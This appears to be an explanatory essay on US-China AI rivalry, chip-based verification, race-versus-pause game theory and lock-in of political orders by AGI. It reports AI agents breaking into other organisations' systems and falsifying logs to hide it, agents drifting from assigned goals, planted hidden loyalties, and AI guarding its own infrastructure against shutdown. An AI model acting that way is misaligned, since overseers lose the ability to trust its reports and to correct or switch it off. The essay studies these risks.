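The rivals would first have to trust the second processor. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security chips could withstand an attack by a determined government. They also mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. China could reasonably worry about an American design, and the United States about a Chinese one. Each could therefore supply its own processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise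 the cost of security from, say, 5 per cent of a chip's price to 10 per cent.

Someone would also have to watch the chip factories. Aarne and Petrie want representatives of each bloc on site, random assignment of chips to testing centres, and a detailed examination of about one chip in a thousand. If a country slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the examiners would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). The chance falls to about 10 per cent with 100 altered chips and 0.1 per cent with one. The examinations are therefore more likely to expose a large secret training project, which needs many chips, than a thief, who might need only one to copy a powerful model out of the system.

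An international body would keep a register of chip factories, data centres and older chips that lack the second processor. National spy agencies would look for anything missing from it. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could spread fairly quickly, but rival states would need longer to trust it. Governments are currently much better at counting data centres than at checking what happens inside them.

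### When both sides would rather pause

Even perfect inspection would not help if one side preferred to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when two self-interested states would both stop racing towards superintelligence. In its model, each state chooses once, either to race or to pause for safety.

In the model, a state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states suffer a catastrophe worth −C. The chance of this is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

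Suppose the two are evenly matched and W is 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 per cent, but it then has about a 69 per cent chance of a safe win and a 12 per cent chance of a catastrophe. Racing is worth about 0.69 − 0.12 × C, which is less than 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6. So if its rival pauses, a government does better by pausing too only if it sees the gap between losing and catastrophe as at least about 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing.

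The general condition for a state to keep to a mutual pause is

C > W × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q / r − 1

where r is the risk of catastrophe from racing and q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. The symbol σ stands for uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a state gains by cutting corners.

A state that expects its rival to race has much less reason to pause. If it paused, it would have only an 18 per cent chance of winning, and its rival could still cause a catastrophe. The table uses the paper's formulas to show how large C must be for both states to pause in each case.

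| Situation | C needed if each trusts the other to pause | C needed if each expects the other to race |
|---|---|---|
| Even rivals, winner takes all (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Unequal rivals, with a 73% and a 27% chance of winning | 2.8 | 13.4 |

In the first row, the outcome depends on trust whenever C is between 1.6 and 8.9. Both states will pause if each expects the other to pause, and both will race if neither expects this.

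A moderate lead can reverse this result. When C is 2, evenly matched states could keep to a pause. But if one state's lead gives it a 73 per cent chance of winning, the other can raise its own chance from 27 to 62 per cent by racing alone. Racing alone is worth 0.34 to the follower, compared with 0.27 from pausing, so it races. The leader also does better by racing. Both end up worse off than if they had paused, the leader with 0.32 instead of 0.73 and the follower with −0.07 instead of 0.27.

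The model's "pause" is milder than a ban, because one of the states still eventually builds superintelligence, but more carefully. Each state also chooses only once, so neither can respond if it catches the other cheating. The model also assumes that taking more risk makes a state faster. If the risk from racing doubled to 30 per cent, the C needed in the first row would fall to 0.6 for states that trusted each other, but it would rise to about 21 for states that did not, because a rival that cut more corners would be harder to beat.

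RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2026) also accounts for what states earn from AI before they reach AGI. Losing those earnings makes a pause more expensive. If the lost income cut the value of a mutual pause from 0.5 to 0.4 in the first row, the necessary C would rise from 1.6 to 2.4.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would raise C. Their evidence includes opinion polls, open letters and the safety institutes that several governments set up from 2023. This is weak evidence about the leaders who would sign an agreement, since voters' fears do not show how a president weighs catastrophe against defeat. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

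### When cheating would pay

Aarne and Petrie start with an agreement already in force and ask whether either side would cheat. The agreement is worth 1 to each. If someone cheats, it collapses into a race. Winning that race is worth U, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. Both sides keep to the agreement as long as

U × (1 − d) × p < 1

where d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and p is the cheater's chance of winning if it does not.

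| Value of winning (U) | Chance of catastrophe (d) | Agreement holds if the cheater's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

Inspection helps by keeping the cheater's head start short. If the other side notices the cheating within weeks, the cheater's chance of winning may stay close to 50 per cent. But Aarne and Petrie's result depends heavily on how much each government wants to win. In the first row, a state that expected a 65 per cent chance of winning would keep to the agreement if it valued winning at 1.5, but would cheat if it valued winning at 2.

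Their assumption that losing is as bad as a catastrophe may also overstate how stable agreements are, as they acknowledge. If losing were worth 0.5, the limit in the first row would fall from 74 to 61 per cent.

The same calculation shows whether a leader would join. A state with an 80 per cent chance of winning would refuse in the first row, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8). Its rival could persuade it with concessions that made the agreement worth 1.1. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the follower is the reluctant one, because the leader keeps its advantage during the pause. Aarne and Petrie's agreement gives both sides equal shares, so a state that is far enough ahead would rather race. Negotiators would therefore have to settle what happens to the lead.

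Rules built into chips would make cheating harder than inspection alone would. But a country that found a way around them could gain a long lead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. Under inspection alone, everyone would keep unrestricted chips, so rivals could respond quickly to cheating, though the resulting race might start very suddenly.

Someone would also have to update the rules as AI changed. The chips could be designed to work fully only if several governments regularly approved new software. If three blocs all had to agree, any one of them could halt the whole industry. If two were enough, they could join to make demands of the third.

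### Could AI enforce a settlement?

In both models, the rivals must police each other because no court has authority over them. AI might eventually do the policing for them. States have occasionally created an enforcer above themselves, as the American states did when they formed a federal government, but rival great powers have never given any institution enough force to bind them all.

An AI system could be easier to trust than such an institution if its makers could guarantee that it would always follow the agreed rules. It could examine both sides' secrets and report only whether each had complied, which would largely remove Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. If the rivals gave it control of weapons, it could also punish whoever broke the agreement. The rivals might train it together, inspect its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and keep joint custody of it.

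Leaders could accept such a system without trusting it completely if the agreement looked better than war or falling hopelessly behind. By then, AI might already run much of their armies and economies, and leaders might be used to acting on its advice. They could begin with something narrow, such as a shared warning system, and expand the agreement each time a step held. If this went far enough, they could hand over most of their weapons and stop spending on the contest. Such a settlement might be very hard to undo.

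Each of these steps is uncertain, and trust may be the hardest. A Chinese leader who relied on Chinese AI would have no reason to trust an American system, or a joint one that American engineers helped build. Current systems do not inspire much confidence either. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

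Either side could also sabotage a jointly built system. Engineers cannot yet reliably predict a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights, so one country might plant a hidden loyalty that the other failed to find. Any tool for detecting the sabotage would need checking too. The rivals could instead use two systems, one from each side, and act only when both systems agreed. That would prevent some abuses, but either country could then block a punishment by having its system disagree.

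Power might also shift before the enforcer was ready. If the rivals needed three years to build and test it, but one expected a decisive advantage in two, that country would have little reason to wait for a binding agreement, and the other might prefer to attack. To avoid this, AI would have to speed up negotiation and verification at least as much as it sped up weapons research.

Handing over the weapons would be another dangerous moment. If each side promised to surrender 100 missiles on the same day, a side that broke its promise would have 100 while its rival had none. If they surrendered five at a time, a cheat would gain an advantage of only five before the other side stopped. Small steps are safer but take longer, so the balance of power is more likely to change in the meantime.

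A state nearing a decisive advantage might try to force an agreement on its rivals. It could offer them guarantees of independence if they joined early and worse terms if they waited. The rivals could threaten to attack while they still had the means. These pressures might lead both sides to negotiate, but judging by past military threats, rivals often refuse when they think a demand endangers their survival. A coerced agreement would have a better chance if the stronger state also placed its own weapons under the control of whoever enforces the agreement.

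An AI-enforced agreement might serve only those who made it. If the AI systems enforcing it obeyed individual leaders, two presidents could use them to divide power between themselves and leave everyone else without a say.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The agreements the United States and China have reached so far avoid most of these problems because they limit very little. In September 2026 the two governments held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

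Later that month, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents got into a Chinese power company's network by accident, Beijing might think it was under attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such a breach was not deliberate. A prompt warning would help, although a government that had ordered an attack might send the same message.

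Neither government has published a definition of an "incident". Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents and then agree when to notify each other. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists more unsettled questions, including how quickly a government must report, what it must share and what happens if it stays silent.

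On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to preserve human control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Six days later his government tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

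Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In a speech the same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations that sought to control AI.

Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes such an agreement. In its account of the meeting, China said AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In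 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

| Promise | Where it appears | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a dialogue on AI | Both governments' statements | Whether officials meet |
| Create a channel for AI incidents | Both governments' statements | Whether warnings arrive, but not whether some are missing |
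| Keep humans involved in major military operations | Bessent's account | Very little without access to secret command systems |
| Set joint guardrails | Trump's remarks | Nothing until they define them |

Human involvement in military decisions would be especially hard to verify. An officer might study an AI system's recommendation for an hour or approve it in two seconds, and a foreign government would see the same missile launch either way. Proving that a human was involved might require access to the command networks that an attacker would most like to disable. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

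The promises could still be useful. Neither government would have to reveal its best algorithms or give up any chips to use the incident channel, so it needs much less trust than a pause would. But it would leave each side free to race. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

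The next round of the dialogue was due in November, on the 27th according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (United Daily News, 2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, but it is unconfirmed whether the two sides met. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) suggests that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Each government could enforce such duties on its own companies without admitting foreign inspectors, but the other would have to take its word that the companies had complied.

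## Which outcomes could be reversed later?

The table ranks six possible outcomes of an AI race from easiest to hardest to reverse. Washington or Beijing could abandon the AI incident channel at any time and lose little, but nobody could reverse human extinction.

| Outcome | Who could reverse it | How |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial or technical lead | Rivals, customers, or the leader's own government | Copying, better products or a court order |
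| A published model | Nobody can recall the copies, but others can limit the harm | Repairing the flaws it exploits, restricting chips |
| A military balance | Governments | Rearmament, a treaty or a war |
| A political order enforced by AI | Its rulers, or a foreign power | A change of mind, a conquest or a failure of the AI |
| Loss of human control | The AI systems, or people who can still switch them off | Giving power back, or taking it back by force |
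| Extinction | Nobody | None |

A published model is hard to rank by how reversible it is. One saved copy is enough to spread it again, even if every website deletes the file, but much of the harm may be temporary. If the model finds flaws in banking software, banks can repair them. Instructions for making a dangerous virus would stay useful for longer, because a vaccine takes much more time to develop and distribute than a software repair. A military balance takes years to change, and a country that rearms gives its rival a reason to attack first.

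People could lose control even without an AI takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how workers could lose their economic leverage to AI, and then their political influence, perhaps permanently. Strikes, for example, would achieve nothing if nobody needed the strikers' work. A government could still reverse this as long as it controlled the police and the power stations. If AI systems that resisted correction took over, people might have no way to regain power unless the systems gave it back.

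Human extinction could not be reversed, but another species might later build a civilisation on Earth. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, this would more likely than not happen in the hundreds of millions of years available.

### The argument for lock-in

*Lock-in* means that some feature of the world is fixed for a very long time and people cannot change it from within. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make this possible for a whole political order. MacAskill restates their argument with the example of a global hegemon that wants to preserve a constitution for ever.

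The hegemon first has to preserve its goals exactly. A written constitution preserves the words, but later readers disagree about what they mean. The hegemon could instead train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal. Computers can copy the AGI's weights exactly and check them for damage. Centuries later, officials could restart the original system and ask it how a clause applied to something the drafters had never imagined. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

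Copying also solves the problem of disloyal staff. Human officials retire, and their replacements may want different things. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. It could also use the snapshot to check whether systems that had learned on the job still had the same goals.

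The order must then be able to enforce its rules without relying on human obedience. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees and well over 100,000 informants to watch 16 million people. When some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. An AI system could read everyone's messages without informants, and armed robots might not hold back. In MacAskill's example, the machines that serve as police and soldiers obey the constitution and stop anyone from building machines that don't obey it.

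Governments already use less capable AI for some of this work. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examines how the design and deployment of these systems can expand a state's power to coerce, weaken accountability and help authorities suppress dissent before it appears. The study treats these as practices any kind of government can adopt. An elected government could therefore put many of these systems in place before anyone decided to use them to stay in power.

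Finally, the order has to survive disasters. Suppose the AGI's weights are stored at five sites, each with a 1 per cent chance of destruction in any year, and the surviving sites replace any lost copies at the end of each year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all five in the same year is one in ten billion, or about one in ten thousand over a million years. A shared software flaw would be more dangerous than floods or earthquakes because it could ruin every copy at once.

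The argument assumes that engineers have solved *alignment*, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. It also assumes that no outside rival can overthrow the order, either because no such rival exists or because defence is much easier than attack. A country could lock in its own government without ruling the world, but only for as long as it could protect itself. Two rivals could also lock in a treaty if each could verify that all the other's military and police AI would comply with it.

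Neither assumption holds in late 2026. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other organisations' systems, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls lock-in a weak point of his own case.

### Persistent path-dependence

MacAskill prefers the term *persistent path-dependence* because rulers might be free to change the existing order but never do so. He applies it to effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, that last for a meaningful part of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse. He argues against the view that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade.

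AI-run institutions are one of seven mechanisms MacAskill describes, and three others would also give people more control over the distant future. Rulers might avoid death through medicine or by making digital copies of themselves. He imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his own mind. People might design the next generation, including its preferences, so that a dictator's subjects sincerely supported him and needed no surveillance. They might also alter their own minds, for instance so that they could not doubt a religion or a party.

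The remaining three mechanisms would reduce the disruptions that have upset earlier plans. New inventions would stop overturning the balance of power once people had discovered nearly everything. If one group dominated the world, it would face no foreign competition. If several groups remained but none could successfully attack another, each might keep what it had indefinitely.

A regime would not need all these tools on its first day. If it could secure itself for ten years, it might use that time to work out how to survive another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk to the regime declines. Suppose each period is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in the first ten years. If the risk halves with each new period, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance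 of lasting for ever. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, the regime has a 48 per cent chance of surviving the first seven periods, or 1,270 years, and it eventually falls.

MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the long-run value of the future by about a third, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is his personal judgement, and it depends on AGI bringing explosive technological progress.

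### What would still bring down a dominant power?

Earlier dominant powers fell for reasons that AI would affect differently:

| Cause of decline | Likely effect of AI | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overstretch | Weakens it, since machines could guard territory more cheaply | Rulers might take on new commitments as fast as costs fell |
| Fights over succession | Removes them if an AGI holds power, weakens them if rulers live longer | Human rulers could still quarrel over who commands the AI |
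| Revolt | Weakens it greatly if machines replace soldiers and police | Rebels might find one flaw that disables every machine |
| An outside rival with local allies | Removes it only if no rival remains | A nuclear-armed rival could shelter or arm the opposition |
| Diffusion of technology | Worsens it where rivals can copy models, weakens it where the leader controls the chips | A thief might need only one copy of the weights |

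Weakening most of these causes would not be enough for lock-in. If each of the five causes had a 0.5 per cent chance of bringing down a regime in any year, half of such regimes would fall within 28 years. If AI removed four of the causes, half would still fall within about 140 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a total risk below one in a million per year.

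Using identical machines could also create a new risk, because an army of copies could fail all at once. A human army has thousands of officers, who rarely change sides on the same day.

### Would the AI keep its goals?

Current AI systems do not always keep the goals they are given. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told AI agents to run a simulated investment fund for maximum profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed them to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, gradually abandoned the profit goal. The newer models, all from 2025, kept to it almost perfectly for thirty rounds. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini partway through, several continued to drift from the profit goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this drift across the experiments.

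A lasting AI order would involve a very long series of such handovers. A regime could restart from a clean copy each time, as MacAskill proposes, but the copy would still need a record of events since its training, and that record might contain its predecessor's mistakes.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents were much more likely to break rules that conflicted with values they held strongly, such as security and privacy. A regime that ordered such an agent to spy on everyone might have trouble keeping it obedient. Some failures are harder to predict. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Every model sometimes had a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered, and running out of memory did not seem to be the cause.

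These experiments test early systems over short periods, so they cannot show that stable goals are impossible. They do show that much work remains before anyone could rely on an AI to keep its goals for a century. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), armed forces still lack a standard way to tell whether an agent has drifted from its goal or sensibly adapted to new information.

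*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term, because a government can neither frighten an AI agent nor win its loyalty. MacAskill and Moorhouse think permanent loyalty would be much easier to get from AI than from people. The disagreement is mainly about whether alignment will work. If alignment fails, the rulers may lose power, but their subjects might not regain it, because the AI could escape everyone's control.

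### Quarrels, doubts and mistakes

Even a perfectly obedient AGI needs a way to determine whom to obey. Suppose its constitution requires it to follow the lawful president, and two candidates claim to have won. The AGI could settle the dispute if the constitution gave it that power, but the rivals would have to agree on this in advance. Each would also have a reason to tamper with the AGI while engineers were still building it. An alliance of hegemons would have the same problem whenever its members disagreed about the original bargain.

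Rulers may also change their minds, or choose successors who do. In 1969 the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor, expecting him to preserve the regime. After Franco died in 1975, the new king helped to dismantle it, and Spain held free elections in 1977. A ruler who trained an AI successor might avoid Franco's mistake, but he could still change his own mind unless he gave up the power to amend the AI's instructions. To give up that power, he would have to trust that he would never regret what he wrote.

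The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that immortality would not by itself keep an AI's values stable, since cities, companies and nations can live for centuries while their values change a great deal. He also doubts that one AI system will improve fast enough to take over the world. Proponents of lock-in can reply to the first point that an AI, unlike a city, could be restarted from an exact copy of its original self. They have a weaker reply to the second, because their argument largely assumes a takeover.

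In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson suggests that a government without outside competitors might decay. He points out that large software systems become harder to change as programmers add to them, until someone replaces them. Legal codes grow more tangled, and older companies grow more slowly. He also cites a 2023 survival analysis of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that the risk of collapse rose steeply for about two centuries after a state formed and then levelled off.

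MacAskill expects better forecasting to prevent many of the mistakes that ruined earlier rulers. An AI might correct mistakes in how it pursued its goals, such as a bad harvest plan. But it would have no reason to correct a mistake in the goals, and might treat anyone who tried as a threat. Decay might not free people quickly either, because a government without rivals could survive for a long time even if it governed badly. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson describes a worse possibility that he later decided he had overlooked, a world government that pursued bad values competently.

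### Control across space

Distance would make it hard for one government to rule many star systems. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, and a reply takes as long again. A message would take about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. If a distant colony rebelled, its rulers on Earth would find out long after the revolt had succeeded or failed.

Supporters of the lock-in argument can reply that an order could hold together without messages if every spacecraft carried the same AI with the same instructions. But the copies would learn from different experiences, and nobody on Earth could check them in time. Distance might therefore break up a central government while preserving the first division of territory. If attacking a star system is much harder than defending it, whoever arrives first could keep it indefinitely. MacAskill thinks probes could leave for every star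 in the galaxy surprisingly soon after an explosion in AI capabilities.

Resources in the solar system could matter much earlier. *How to make the future better*, another essay in MacAskill's series, warns that a country or company with a temporary technical lead could claim those that nobody owns. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so the first to capture much of it could outgrow everyone else without fighting. A lead that rivals could have reversed within a few years on Earth might then become permanent.

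Even a galactic order might not last for ever. Hanson expects any civilisation from Earth to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

### Designing a settlement that people can repair

Features that make a settlement hard to break also make it hard to correct if it turns out to be a bad one. Patell and Guest propose AI that would always respect other countries' sovereignty, but they acknowledge that the same technology could lock in malicious principles. National constitutions have the same problem. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. The American constitution originally protected the slave trade in a similar way, by forbidding any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808.

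The American ban on amendments about the slave trade had a time limit, and Congress outlawed the trade as soon as the ban expired. A time limit guarantees that a mistake will come up for discussion, but it also ends the protection of terms that work. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. An expiry date can also make the years before it dangerous, because a country that expects to be weaker by then may prefer to fight first, while one that expects to be stronger will wait and demand more.

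Negotiators could reduce this danger by making some terms last longer than others. The United States and China might promise never to attack each other's laboratories, but fix their shares of computing power for only three years. That would preserve the promise most likely to prevent a war and let them correct a division of computing power that new technology had made unfair.

Review clauses keep the terms in force while the parties discuss changes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, provided for a review every five years and a decision after 25 years on whether to continue it. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Reviews have continued, but those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. A review of an AI-enforced settlement would also need people who were free to criticise it. If the AI controlled what they read, or earlier rulers had designed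 their preferences, even a unanimous vote to continue would be very weak evidence that the settlement should be kept.

Divided control prevents any ruler from changing the rules alone. Suppose five independent bodies each hold a key to the system. Each has a 10 per cent chance of supporting a harmful change and an 80 per cent chance of supporting a necessary repair.

| Keys needed | Chance that a harmful change passes | Chance that a necessary repair passes |
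|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring all five keys nearly eliminates harmful changes but blocks two thirds of necessary repairs. In practice, the bodies holding the keys would not be independent, and one that benefited from a mistake might refuse to correct it no matter how often the others asked.

MacAskill accepts that preventing a bad lock-in may require locking in some institutions, such as limits on how large any one country's population can grow. Hanson replies that a central authority strong enough to impose those limits could itself become a lasting tyranny. Dividing that authority would reduce the danger only if its members could still act against the AI that enforced their decisions. If five governments shared custody of the AI's software but let it guard its own data centres and power stations, they might be unable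 to switch it off even if they voted to.
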